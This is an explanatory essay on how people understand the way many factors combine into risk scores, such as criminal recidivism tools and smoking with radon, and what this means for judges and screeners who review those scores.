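# How well people understand the way many factors combine into a risk score, and what this means for human oversight

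## What there is to understand when many factors produce one risk score

A risk score is an estimate of how likely some outcome is for one person, such as a defendant committing another offence, a child coming to harm or a patient having a stroke. A statistical model calculates the score from facts about the person, and courts, child-welfare offices and hospitals consult it before making decisions. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) traces the points-based scoring tables used in American criminal justice back to a model from 1928. Nearly every US state now has some kind of criminal risk assessment tool, according to *Risk Assessment*, The Appeal's explainer for general readers.

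A person usually makes the final decision. This reviewer, who may be a judge or a screener taking calls about suspected child abuse, sees the score and can accept it or depart from it. Departing from the model's recommendation is called an override. The law often relies on reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. Whether they can do so depends at least partly on how well they understand the way many facts combine into one number.

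A factor is any fact that enters the calculation, such as age or number of past arrests. Psychologists call it a "cue" and computer scientists a "feature". The model gives each factor a weight, which developers set by fitting the model to past cases with known outcomes. The resulting score may be a probability, a number from 1 to 10, or a category such as "high risk".

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a probability into a category, and a score with a threshold is a classifier. If three defendants have risks of 15%, 35% and 60%, a threshold of 50% marks one of them as high risk and a threshold of 30% marks two. Lowering the threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, therefore call the choice a matter of values that data cannot settle. Categories can also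 be misread. The US federal courts' pretrial tool sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5, and The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of those at level 5 go on to face a new charge while on release, but a judge might suppose that level 5 means a risk of 80% or more.

### Adding factors up

In an additive combination, each factor adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other factors are. The crudest version adds percentage points. If the starting risk is 10%, youth adds 10 points and a criminal record adds 20, then a young defendant with a record gets 40%. With enough factors, this rule will produce risks above 100%, which is one reason many models add on the log-odds scale instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower risks have negative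 log-odds, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

Wang and colleagues fitted a very small model of this kind to the records of 1,954 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict a new charge within two years. Everyone starts at log-odds of −2. A defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for having four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The risk is then 1 / (1 + e^−(−2 + points)), which gives the following values.

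| Points | Log-odds | Risk | Added by the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 percentage points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 percentage points |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 percentage points |

The rule is strictly additive. Each factor adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of any defendant who has it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The increase in percentage points, however, depends on which other factors the defendant has. Being 31 or younger adds 15 points for someone with neither of the other factors and 23 for someone with one of them. If the model had a fourth factor of the same weight, it would add 15 points for someone with the other three, raising the risk from 73% to 88%.

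The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) describes a treatment that lowers everyone's log-odds by 1. It cuts a 50% risk to 27%, a reduction of 23 percentage points, but a 27% risk to 12%, a reduction of 15. The reduction approaches zero as the starting risk nears 0% or 100%.

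So whether the effect of age depends on a person's record can't be answered without specifying the scale. In the Broward table, youth matters more for defendants with a record when risk is measured in percentages, but not in log-odds. Anyone testing how well people understand such relationships has to decide which answer to mark as correct, and that decision can change whether the same people appear to understand them.

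### Interaction and redundancy

An interaction is a relationship in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts use before trial, includes an interaction in its score for violent offending. A current violent charge adds two points, or three if the defendant is 20 or younger. Being 20 therefore adds a point if the defendant is charged with assault, but not if the charge is theft. This interaction is of order two because it involves two factors. If the third point applied only to young defendants with a violent charge and another case pending, the order would be three.

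Redundancy is overlap between factors that tend to occur together. Suppose 40% of defendants with several past arrests reoffend, compared with 20% of other defendants, and the same two rates hold for defendants who have been to jail and those who haven't. Someone who adds both 20-point gaps to the 20% would estimate a 60% risk for a defendant with both factors. But if mostly the same people have both factors, the true figure may be closer to 42%.

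A larger additive model that Wang and colleagues fitted to about 250,000 records from Kentucky is a real example of this. Having two or more prior arrests adds 0.68 to the log-odds, which can raise the predicted risk by up to 17 percentage points. Having two or more prior charges adds 0.01, which raises it by at most a third of a point. Both counts include only matters that ended in conviction, so anyone with two such arrests has at least two such charges. Charges get almost no weight because the arrest count already provides most of the same information.

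Redundancy and interaction are easy to confuse. Factors are redundant when they tend to occur together in a population, and an additive rule can account for this by giving some of them smaller weights. An interaction means that one factor's effect depends on the values of the others, which an additive rule cannot represent. A judge who combines facts by intuition would need some way of handling both.

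### How many combinations there are, and how many matter

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors. If all nine were yes-or-no facts, they would form 36 pairs and 84 triples, and each pair or triple could in principle have its own interaction. Including larger sets brings the total to 502 possible interactions, on top of the nine separate effects. The statistical paper *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012) describes fitting such models as challenging even with a moderate number of factors. Another, *Quantifying and estimating additive measures of interaction from case-control data* (2017), sets out a model that includes every possible interaction. For p yes-or-no factors, it needs 2^p − 1 parameters plus a baseline. With nine factors, that makes 512 in total, one for each profile a person could have. Broward's 1,954 defendants would average fewer than four per profile, far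 too few to estimate 512 separate risks.

But most of these interactions may be negligible. According to the textbook chapter *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions*, only a few of them, if any, are likely to account for much of the variation in an outcome. Statisticians look first at interactions between two factors, because interactions among three or more tend to matter less. They usually include an interaction in a model only if the factors in it also have effects of their own.

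Testing whether this holds for reoffending requires a measure of how well a model predicts, usually AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the values for six American pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

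On the Kentucky records, Wang and colleagues' additive models predicted any new conviction within two years with an AUC between 0.745 and 0.748. A model that also allowed a few interactions between pairs of factors reached 0.751. XGBoost, which builds a hundred or more small decision trees and can pick up interactions among several factors at once, reached 0.759. In Broward, with far fewer records, XGBoost did slightly worse than an additive model, at 0.655 against 0.670. There is redundancy here too, since a Kentucky model with only three rows, all about the number of prior arrests, reached 0.708.

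*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) also found that many methods, some simple and some very complex, predict reoffending about equally well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a possible reason. Complex methods gain most on material such as images, sound and text, which contains many non-linear patterns, whereas criminal risk assessment uses a short list of facts like age, record and employment. Most tools in use are additive or close to it, apparently including COMPAS, the best-known commercial one.

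AUC averages over everybody, so it would barely reflect an interaction that mattered a great deal for a small group, such as teenagers charged with violence. Still, if an additive rule does nearly as well as anything else, a person who misses every interaction loses little accuracy overall. Giving factors the wrong weights, or counting the same information twice, could easily reduce accuracy more. An experiment in which people fail to read a three-way interaction is therefore weaker evidence about human review of risk scores than it may seem.

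### Four abilities that people call understanding

Suppose a 24-year-old defendant has five misdemeanour charges, the most recent from last year. The Broward table puts his risk at 73%. A judge who "understands" his case might be able to do any of four things.

She might be good at forecasting the outcome by judging how likely he is to face a new charge within two years. She doesn't need a model for this, and the only way to measure her skill is to compare her forecasts for many defendants with what happens later.

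She might simulate the model, that is, predict its output for him. Under the strict definition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, though the paper concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues (2026) keep essentially the same definition and distinguish simulation from decomposability, where a person can examine each part of a model separately. The three-row Broward table meets both definitions. The larger Kentucky model, with 28 weights spread over more than a dozen factors, is decomposable because a person can chart what each factor contributes, but few people could add up all the contributions in their heads.

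She might notice that the model is wrong about him, perhaps because the five charges belong to a cousin with the same name, or because he has an illness that makes another offence very unlikely.

Or she might have self-insight, which means knowing how much weight her own judgement gave to his age and how much to his record. Even professionals can lack self-insight. American federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors when they decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but a study summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges appear to use only two of them.

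These abilities don't seem to rise and fall together, which is inconvenient because simulation is easy to test and the others are not. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people. It found that a simple model with visible workings was easier to simulate, but that seeing the workings could make people worse at spotting the model's large mistakes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca and Gajos, 2020) found that results on tests of how well people predict an AI system's output did not predict results on tests of how well they decide with its help. A study that measures one of the four abilities is therefore rather weak evidence about the other three.

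### The argument, and where it is open to dispute

With these distinctions in hand, one can set out an argument against relying on human review, in three steps:

1. People grasp joint relationships between many factors and a risk poorly.
2. Reviewing a risk score requires grasping such a relationship.
3. Case-by-case human review is therefore a weak safeguard.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether people have a poor understanding of how factors combine. Researchers have asked academics to interpret interactions among up to five variables, and members of the public to judge the joint danger of smoking and radon. They have also studied how clinicians and students predict from several cues, and compared how bail magistrates explain their reasoning with what they decide. Other studies compare people with algorithms at predicting reoffending, though a person can predict well without being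 able to explain how.

It is harder to test directly whether people need to understand how the factors combine in order to review a score. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers show people more of how a model works and then measure whether they catch more of its errors. Some display the model's weights beside apartment prices, and others chart how much each factor contributed to a score. The best test of the conclusion about safeguards is what happens when judges and child-welfare screeners receive real scores, and how that compares with what they are legally expected to do.

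The claim that reviewers must understand how the factors combine is the most open to dispute, because a reviewer may know relevant facts that are missing from the model's data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. They add that judges respond not only to such useful facts but also to things that carry little or no information, such as demeanour or their own fatigue.

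A judge who knows something the score doesn't reflect can sometimes act on it without knowing how factors combine. If the charges belong to the defendant's cousin, for example, she can throw the score out. But most extra facts only raise or lower the risk, and she has to decide by how much. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage of simple points tables that users can add their own factors, for instance by subtracting three points for drug treatment to offset four for past drug arrests. To arrive at three, the user has to judge how much treatment matters relative to everything else in the table and how far the other factors already reflect it, which again requires understanding how the factors combine. Even a correct adjustment changes the risk by different amounts for different defendants. In the Broward table, subtracting one point lowers one defendant's risk from 73% to 50% and another's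 from 12% to 5%.

How often reviewers have decisive facts, rather than facts they must weigh, is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a courtroom and a telephone screening desk. Reviewers may also override a recommendation for reasons other than risk. A sentencing judge, for example, may depart from one because of how much punishment the offence deserves, and she does not need to understand the score to do that.

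## Academics asked to read interactions among up to five variables

The most direct support for the claim that people grasp joint relationships poorly comes from an experiment on interactions, where one factor's effect depends on the values of others. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues showed bar graphs of interactions to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between interactions of three factors and interactions of four. With five factors, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), and at four factors they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

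The graphs showed fictitious data on everyday topics, such as which cakes people prefer. Each graph came with an incomplete verbal description, and participants chose the wording that made it fit the graph. Every factor had only two values, such as fresh or frozen.

### What a fourth factor adds

Suppose people rate low-fat cakes out of 10 and the averages come out as follows. (The numbers are invented, but the factors come from the cake problems.)

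| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 3 | 6 |

People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. Among plain cakes, this preference is 2 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate, and among iced cakes it is 5 points stronger. Icing therefore widens the gap between the flavours by 3 points, which makes this a three-way interaction. Someone who averaged over icing would report a gap of 3.5 points, which is wrong for both plain and iced cakes.

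A fourth factor, richness, adds eight more bars for rich cakes. For these, the gap between the flavours might be 2 points for plain cakes and 3 for iced, so that icing widens it by 1 point instead of 3. To describe the whole pattern, a reader has to see that richness changes how much icing changes the effect of flavour on the preference for freshness. Graeme Halford, the psychologist who led the study, called this "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars". A fifth factor would double the number of bars again, to 32, and add another layer of relations.

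Problems with more factors also take more reading, which could by itself cause mistakes, so Halford, Baker and colleagues compared problems of similar length. They compared two separate two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, with eight bars in each problem, and two three-way interactions with one four-way interaction.

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) repeated these comparisons with 86 college students who knew little about interactions beforehand. After worked examples and practice, each student answered two problems of each type.

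| Problem | Bars | Correct answers, out of 172 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 158 (92%) | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 144 (84%) | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 144 (84%) | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 123 (72%) | 65 seconds |

Students took longer to read two three-way interactions than one, with twice as much material, but made no more mistakes. They had also had more practice by then. Their accuracy dropped when the same number of bars as in the two three-way interactions formed a single four-way interaction. This suggests the difficulty comes from having to consider the factors together, not just from the number of bars.

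The students still did fairly well. Of the 86 students, 50 got both four-way problems right, while guessing among the four answers would have produced about 25% correct on each. People evidently can read a four-way interaction, at least with some training and a description to guide them. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so the finding that people perform at chance on them appears to rest on the original 30 participants.

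### Why it is hard to take an interaction apart

The experiment grew out of a theory that Halford, Wilson and Phillips set out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998). They measure the difficulty of a mental step by its relational complexity, the number of interacting variables a person must keep in mind together to carry it out. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If it also depends on the importance of the occasion, which matters more to people with plenty of money, there are three. If hunger also makes people spend more, but only when they aren't really poor, there are four. The theory puts the "soft limit" of human capacity at one relation among four variables.

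The limit applies to each step, so even a very long task can stay well within it. Counting peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is complex. People handle more complicated tasks by segmentation and chunking. In segmentation, they split a task into smaller steps and do them one after another. In chunking, they recode several variables as one, which makes the step simpler but hides the relations among those variables. A judge who thinks of a defendant as "a young man with a record" has combined age and criminal record into one factor, and can no longer easily tell how much of the risk comes from age.

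Neither method helps much with interactions. In the cake example, the effect of icing depends on flavour, freshness and fat, so a reader can't work it out first and set it aside. Combining icing and flavour into one factor would hide the relationship between them, which the reader has to describe.

Some chunking occurs in the cake problems, and it affects what "four variables" means. In the restaurant example, the outcome counts as a variable, so four variables means three factors and a choice. By that count, a four-way interaction among cake features would involve five variables, because people's ratings are the fifth. But the descriptions encourage readers to treat the difference between a fresh and a frozen cake as one quantity, the preference for fresh, which reduces the count to four. How many factors someone can handle therefore depends partly on how the material is worded.

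### Objections to the theory

Halford, Wilson and Phillips answered several critics in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone had objected that when people succeed at a task that should be too complex, the theory's defenders can always explain it away by saying that people split the task up (segmentation) or recoded it (chunking). Halford and his colleagues replied that the theory constrains such explanations, because people cannot process interacting pieces of information separately. Researchers also need independent evidence of how people perform a task before they calculate its complexity.

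The cake experiment partly answers this objection, because its designers chose a task in which both shortcuts are difficult, though not impossible. Someone with a pencil could work out the four-way interaction above by subtraction, first finding the eight preferences for fresh cake, then the four gaps between flavours, then the two effects of icing, and finally the difference between those effects. Each of the 15 subtractions involves only two numbers and a result.

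The theory allows for this. In their reply, Halford and his co-authors note that anyone can check whether 4/8 equals 12/24 by converting each side to 0.5, which takes only simple steps. But they argue that a person who devises this method, or understands why it works, has to grasp how all four numbers are related. The limit is on what people can understand at once, so a person could follow written instructions for the 15 subtractions and get the right answer without understanding the pattern.

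Another critic, John Sweller, agreed that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of difficulty, but stressed that expertise changes what counts as one unit. He had used this puzzle in earlier work: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The reply shows that the puzzle has the same structure as the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, where x is tomorrow and Sunday is day 1, so the answer is day 4, Wednesday. Most people find the equation far easier because they learned at school how to solve it one step at a time. So a better notation, or training in a method, can make a problem manageable even if a person's capacity stays the same.

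Chalmers and McGonigle argued that people often don't need to combine information. After enough training on pairs, such as A over B and B over C, even pigeons tend to choose correctly between items they have never seen together. Halford and his co-authors accepted that simple associations can explain this, but said that such learning works only for a narrow range of tasks. They also exempted associative learning from their limit. A screener who sees many cases might therefore learn to respond correctly to some combinations of facts without being able to explain how they interact, but she would need to find out the outcomes of enough of those cases. The experiment on reading graphs can't show whether people learn this way.

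### Would tables, practice or a different task change the result?

Halford, Baker and colleagues tested a small group on one kind of verbal task, which participants had to do in their heads. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, a 2009 paper that Halford co-wrote, notes that researchers had not tested the same people on several tasks at this level of complexity. So it was unclear whether someone who struggles with four-way graphs would also struggle with a four-way relationship described in, for example, a case file.

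Replacing the graphs with tables might not help much. In *Flexibility in data interpretation*, people did three tasks that required relating data points to one another. They were faster with graphs than with tables, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. But their performance varied less from task to task with tables, which suggests that tables make it easier to look at the same data in different ways.

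The original participants were already experienced, so ordinary familiarity with such graphs does not remove the difficulty. Du and Sun also tried a mental warm-up. Half of their students completed analogies between distant things, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to food", while the other half only judged whether such analogies were sound. The students who completed analogies then solved four-way problems in about 60 seconds on average, compared with 70 for the others, but did not get significantly more of them right. Long training in a written method might still help, as Sweller's point about expertise suggests.

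More complexity does not always mean more errors, either. In *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data*, 73 people made quick judgements about shapes and colours. They took longer on the more complex relations (2.2 seconds against 1.6) but were slightly more accurate (94% against 91%). The researchers suspect that the simpler trials required more switching between tasks. All these relations were much simpler than a four-way interaction, and the result fits a theory in which accuracy suffers only near the limit of what people can process.

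People may miss much simpler relationships if nobody tells them what to look for. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed online participants simple bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked them to remember interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a phone battery that lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls. When the two battery bars were apart, 58% of viewers missed this, compared with 32% when the bars were next to each other. In a small follow-up with 20 people per version, a graph showed two children's heights at ages 10 and 12, and one child got shorter. Nobody missed this when that child's bars were side by side, but 44% did when they were apart.

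Noticing that a child has shrunk requires comparing only two bars, so these viewers had not reached a limit of four variables. Boger and Franconeri think that people may be able to judge very few relationships at a time, perhaps only one, and that a graph's layout affects which relationships they check. The cake descriptions, by contrast, told readers which comparisons to make. A reviewer looking for a mistake in a risk score usually has no such guide, so she may overlook relationships she would easily understand if someone pointed them out.

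### Long sums are a different matter

The limit gives no reason to doubt that people can understand an additive score, however many factors it has. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (2010) classify addition as a relation among three things (two numbers and their sum) in a later review, *Relational knowledge*. A judge working through the Kentucky model, with its 28 weights, would need only the running total, the next contribution and the new total at each step. She might find this tedious and make slips, but no step would be too complex. She could also study each factor separately, which is not possible when factors interact.

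When risk is given as a percentage, the number of percentage points that youth adds depends on a person's other factors, but only through the total of their points. In the Broward table, youth raises the risk equally for someone whose one other point comes from earlier misdemeanours and for someone whose point comes from a recent charge. A judge can therefore chunk all the other factors into a single total and still work out exactly what youth adds, without the loss of information that chunking usually brings.

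Some tools contain interactions, but these are often simple. The one in the Public Safety Assessment, between youth and a violent charge, is well within the limit the experiment found. Models such as XGBoost can include interactions among more factors than anyone could follow at once, but they predict reoffending barely better than additive models do. At least in criminal justice, then, reviewers may rarely see a score that they can't understand because too many factors interact.

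Reviewing one case is also easier than describing a whole graph. To see how a recent charge changes a defendant's score, a judge only needs to compare the score with what it would be without the charge. She doesn't need to know how the effect of a charge varies across every combination of age and record, unless she wants to decide whether the model treats people like this defendant differently from others, and whether it should.

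If people misunderstand scores that are additive or nearly so, the explanation must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in wrong weights or double counting.

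## Smoking and radon: how people judge two health risks together

People can misjudge a combined risk even when it involves only two factors, well below the number they can consider at once. Smoking and radon are the best-studied example. Radon is a radioactive gas that rises from the ground and can build up inside homes. Like smoking, it causes lung cancer, and the two together are far more dangerous than their separate risks would suggest.

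In *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer* (2005), Darby, Hill and colleagues pooled 13 European studies of 7,148 people with lung cancer and 14,208 without it. They measured radon in becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic metre of air, or Bq/m³, and calculated the risk of lung cancer by age 75. The International Commission on Radiological Protection gives rounded versions of their figures in ICRPaedia's *Risk of Exposure to Radon*.

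| | No radon | 400 Bq/m³ | Added by radon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smoker | 0.41% | 0.67% | 0.26 percentage points |
| Smoker | 10.1% | 16.0% | 5.9 percentage points |

A non-smoker's risk is 0.41%. Smoking alone adds 9.7 percentage points, and radon alone adds 0.26. If the two effects added up, a smoker in a high-radon home would have a risk of about 10.4%. The actual risk is 16%, because radon adds more than 20 times as much to a smoker's risk as to a non-smoker's.

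The 16% depends partly on Darby and colleagues' assumption that radon raises the risk by the same proportion in smokers and non-smokers. Their data fitted this well, but they only narrowly rejected a model in which the two effects add up (P = 0.05). A 2022 review, *Effects of spatial variation in dose delivery*, describes the joint effect as multiplicative or somewhat less, which is still well above the sum of the two effects. Most of the cancers that radon causes in smokers would not occur if they didn't smoke. *Lung cancer incidence attributable to residential radon exposure in Finland* attributes only about 9% of the avoidable radon-related cases among current smokers to radon alone.

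### The same synergy in an additive score

Researchers call a combined risk synergistic if it exceeds the sum of the separate risks, and subadditive if it falls short of that sum. *Tobacco-Smoking and Its Interaction with Radon*, an appendix to a report by the US National Research Council, illustrates how much the label depends on whether the separate effects are added or multiplied. Suppose the number of lung cancer cases per 100,000 miners is 10 with neither exposure, 30 with radon alone, 100 with smoking alone and 200 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 120 cases with both exposures and multiplying them predicts 300, so 200 is above the additive prediction but below the multiplicative one. For public health, the appendix counts anything above the additive figure as synergy, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent as many cases as possible.

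On the log-odds scale, the synergy in the European figures almost disappears. Radon at 400 Bq/m³ adds 0.49 to a non-smoker's log-odds and 0.53 to a smoker's. A strictly additive score like the Broward model would therefore reproduce nearly all of the synergy without an interaction term.

The research on radon is therefore relevant to courts, because someone who expects percentages to add up will also misread ordinary additive scores. A judge who counted 15 percentage points for each factor in the Broward table would expect a defendant with two of them to have a 42% risk, when the correct figure is 50%.

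### What people made of a brochure

Hampson, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Lay Understanding of Synergistic Risk*, interviewed 50 people about smoking, radon and the combination. The participants knew much more about smoking, and 32% knew little or nothing about radon. Even after reading an information brochure, they showed no perception of the synergy between smoking and radon in their ratings of the three hazards. They rated the combination as more controllable than the average of the two single hazards. This is reasonable, since a smoker with radon at home can either quit smoking or reduce the radon.

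Official information on radon can be hard to interpret. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Health Risk of Radon* has a table of how many people in 1,000 "could get lung cancer" at each radon level. At about 150 Bq/m³, the figure is 62 for smokers and 7 for people who never smoked. But Darby and colleagues put a smoker's risk at about 101 in 1,000 with no radon, so the 62 must include only the cancers that radon causes. A reader who takes 62 in 1,000 as a smoker's total risk will greatly underestimate the danger.

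Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the brochure's failure. In *Assessing Perceptions of Synergistic Health Risk* (2003), Hampson, Andrews and colleagues asked 604 people from the community to rate the risk of three combinations of hazards and of each hazard alone. They counted a judgement as synergistic if the person rated the combination as riskier than each hazard alone, a test that someone who merely added the risks would also pass. The large majority passed it for driving while drunk, but participants did not rate radon and smoking synergistically on either of the two scales the researchers used.

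Drunk driving and smoking combined with radon exposure each involve two factors and one outcome, so the number of variables can't explain why people judge them differently. People know how alcohol affects a driver, but few know why tobacco smoke would make radon more dangerous.

### Rating scales can hide what people believe

These ratings may also understate what people know. Suppose someone rates danger from 0 to 6, and gives smoking a 5 and radon a 3. An additive rating for the combination would be 8, but the scale stops at 6, so the person's answer will look subadditive even if they believe the two together are ten times as dangerous as either alone.

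A longer scale removes the ceiling, but a respondent who believes that the risks multiply can give ratings that look additive. If she moves up one step each time the risk doubles, a factor that doubles the risk adds one step, a factor that multiplies it by 16 adds four, and the two together add five.

In *Measuring perceptions of synergistic circulatory disease risk*, French, Gayton and colleagues (2002) examined how much the method matters. They gave 241 undergraduates four descriptions of a woman, combining high or low smoking with high or low contraceptive pill use. Each student estimated her risk of circulatory disease using one of three measures, each with many response options. All three measures gave similar results. Smoking affected the estimates more than the pill did, as it should, and the two effects roughly added up. The subadditive pattern found in most earlier research did not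 appear on any of the measures, which suggests that coarse scales may have caused some of that pattern.

The students may have been right, because the evidence that smoking and the pill are synergistic is mixed. The agreement among three measures also may not extend to other hazards. Two years later, French, Marteau and colleagues studied smoking and family history as causes of cardiac events, and found that the pattern of interaction people perceived depended on how their risk perceptions were measured (*Different measures of risk perceptions yield different patterns of interaction*, 2004).

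A more direct method is to ask people whether the combined risk is less than, equal to or more than the sum of the separate risks. Dawson, Johnson and Luke (2014), in *Using risk model judgements to better understand perceptions of synergistic risks*, concluded from two studies that this method avoids the drawbacks of rating scales. They also found that whether people recognise a synergy depends partly on their experience of the combination and on whether they have had a good opportunity to learn about it.

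### Large synergies are harder to believe

*Do People Believe Combined Hazards Can Present Synergistic Risks?* (2012), by Dawson, Johnson and Luke, reports two earlier experiments in which participants read about additive and synergistic scenarios and judged whether each was possible. The number of people who believed a synergy could occur fell linearly as the synergy grew larger. For certain combinations, participants thought an additive or weakly synergistic risk was more likely than a strongly synergistic one, despite scientific evidence to the contrary. Answers differed little between medical and social hazards, but they did change when the researchers named the drugs in a combination.

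Doubting large interactions is a sensible habit if most are small, as statisticians tend to assume. But when a model correctly gives an unusually high score because two facts together are much worse than either alone, a reviewer may take the score for a mistake and override it.

### Longer lists of risk factors

The number of factors on a list can affect people's judgements in ways that have little to do with what the factors are. Dawson, Johnson and Luke (2017), in *One Too Many?*, asked students to imagine 100 members of a running club on their weekly run and estimate how many would get a minor injury. The description mentioned up to three extra dangers, which people in a pilot study had judged about equally risky: steep hills, an uneven path and two additional miles. The runners met each danger at a different stage of the run, so that participants would have no reason to expect the dangers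 to interact.

In the first study, 126 students each read one version. In the second, 83 others judged all four versions in turn.

| Dangers listed | Estimated injuries, one version per person | Estimated injuries, all versions per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 21.1 |

Students who saw a single version gave about the same estimate for none, one or two dangers, and more than twice that for three. Those who could compare versions raised their estimates fairly evenly with each added danger. Dawson and colleagues think people who see one case form an overall impression of "low" or "high" risk, while comparing cases makes them consider what each factor adds. Individual estimates varied greatly, especially for three dangers, so the exact point where the estimates jumped may not mean much.

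In a third study, 346 Americans estimated online how many of 100 men would have a heart attack. The men were 25 or 65 years old and had up to four risk factors, such as smoking or being overweight. Estimates rose with each additional factor, from 6 to 39 for the younger men and from 18 to 57 for the older ones. The researchers had expected estimates to jump suddenly at fewer risk factors for the older men because they were more vulnerable. This seemed to happen, but the interaction between age and the number of factors was not significant, so the explanation based on vulnerability is rather tentative.

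The estimates in the third study also fell short of a simple sum. For the older men, one factor added about 17 heart attacks on average, so four separate effects would add about 69, but participants added only 40 for all four together. For the younger men, the sum would be 42, and participants added 33. These averages are too noisy for a precise comparison, but they show no sign of synergy, even though most risk factors for heart disease interact synergistically according to the epidemiological research that Dawson and colleagues cite.

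A judge who reads one defendant's file is much like a student who saw only one version. She might rate the risk from two factors about the same as from none, then react strongly to a third, even if it overlaps with the first two. But she has seen other files, and it is unclear how far her memory of them would work like a direct comparison. Asking reviewers to estimate the risk with and without a particular factor would be an easy way to encourage that comparison.

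### Short messages that worked

People can learn about a specific synergy quite quickly. In *Helping Individuals to Understand Synergistic Risks* (2013), Dawson, Johnson and Luke gave 127 postgraduate management students one of four booklets on drinking, smoking and cancer of the oesophagus. The control booklet said only that each habit raises the risk. A second explained that alcohol acts "like a glue" that makes toxins in the smoke stick to the lining of the oesophagus. A third used grids of 100 squares to show that the disease affects 2 in 100 heavy smokers, 6 in 100 heavy drinkers and 29 in 100 people who are both. The fourth combined the explanation and the grids.

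The students then put the booklets away. A questionnaire repeated the two separate risks and asked how the combined risk compared with their sum. It also asked for an estimate of the combined risk, which the researchers counted as accurate if it was between 27 and 31 in 100.

| Booklet | Said the risk exceeds the sum | Gave an accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 43% | 0% |
| Mechanism | 53% | 7% |
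| Numbers | 68% | 59% |
| Mechanism and numbers | 78% | 51% |

The combined booklet raised recognition of the synergy by 35 percentage points over the control, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by nearly five. This was the only significant improvement on that question; the 25-point gain from numbers alone could be due to chance. But with only about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Both booklets with numbers clearly improved the estimates. Students with weaker numerical skills did not do significantly worse, and the exercise took at most 20 minutes.

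Earlier attempts had been less successful or much slower. Dawson and colleagues report that pie charts failed to convey the synergy between radon and smoking, and that bar graphs did not help people tell a synergistic combination from an additive one. One-to-one training worked in a study by Bonnin-Scaon and colleagues, but it took an hour or more per person. They taught people the cancer risk at various levels of drinking and smoking, and told them after each estimate how close they were.

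The results suggest that a page or two could teach reviewers about an interaction that matters in a particular tool, such as the one between youth and a violent charge in the Public Safety Assessment. The students answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the lesson would last. Even then, over 40% of those who had just seen 29 black squares could not give a number close to 29. The students also answered only about the combination they had read about, so we don't know whether they would recognise a different synergy.

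Writing a booklet for each pair of factors would be impractical, but reviewers of additive scores may not need them. They could instead learn one rule, that each factor adds more percentage points to a 30% risk than to a 3% risk. None of these experiments tested whether people can learn such a rule and apply it to new cases.

The most effective booklet also taught students why alcohol makes smoking more dangerous, not just by how much. Risk scores usually lack this kind of explanation. A model fitted to court records can supply the numbers, but not the reason why youth and a violent charge together should predict more violence than either would suggest alone.

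## Clinicians and students who predict from several cues

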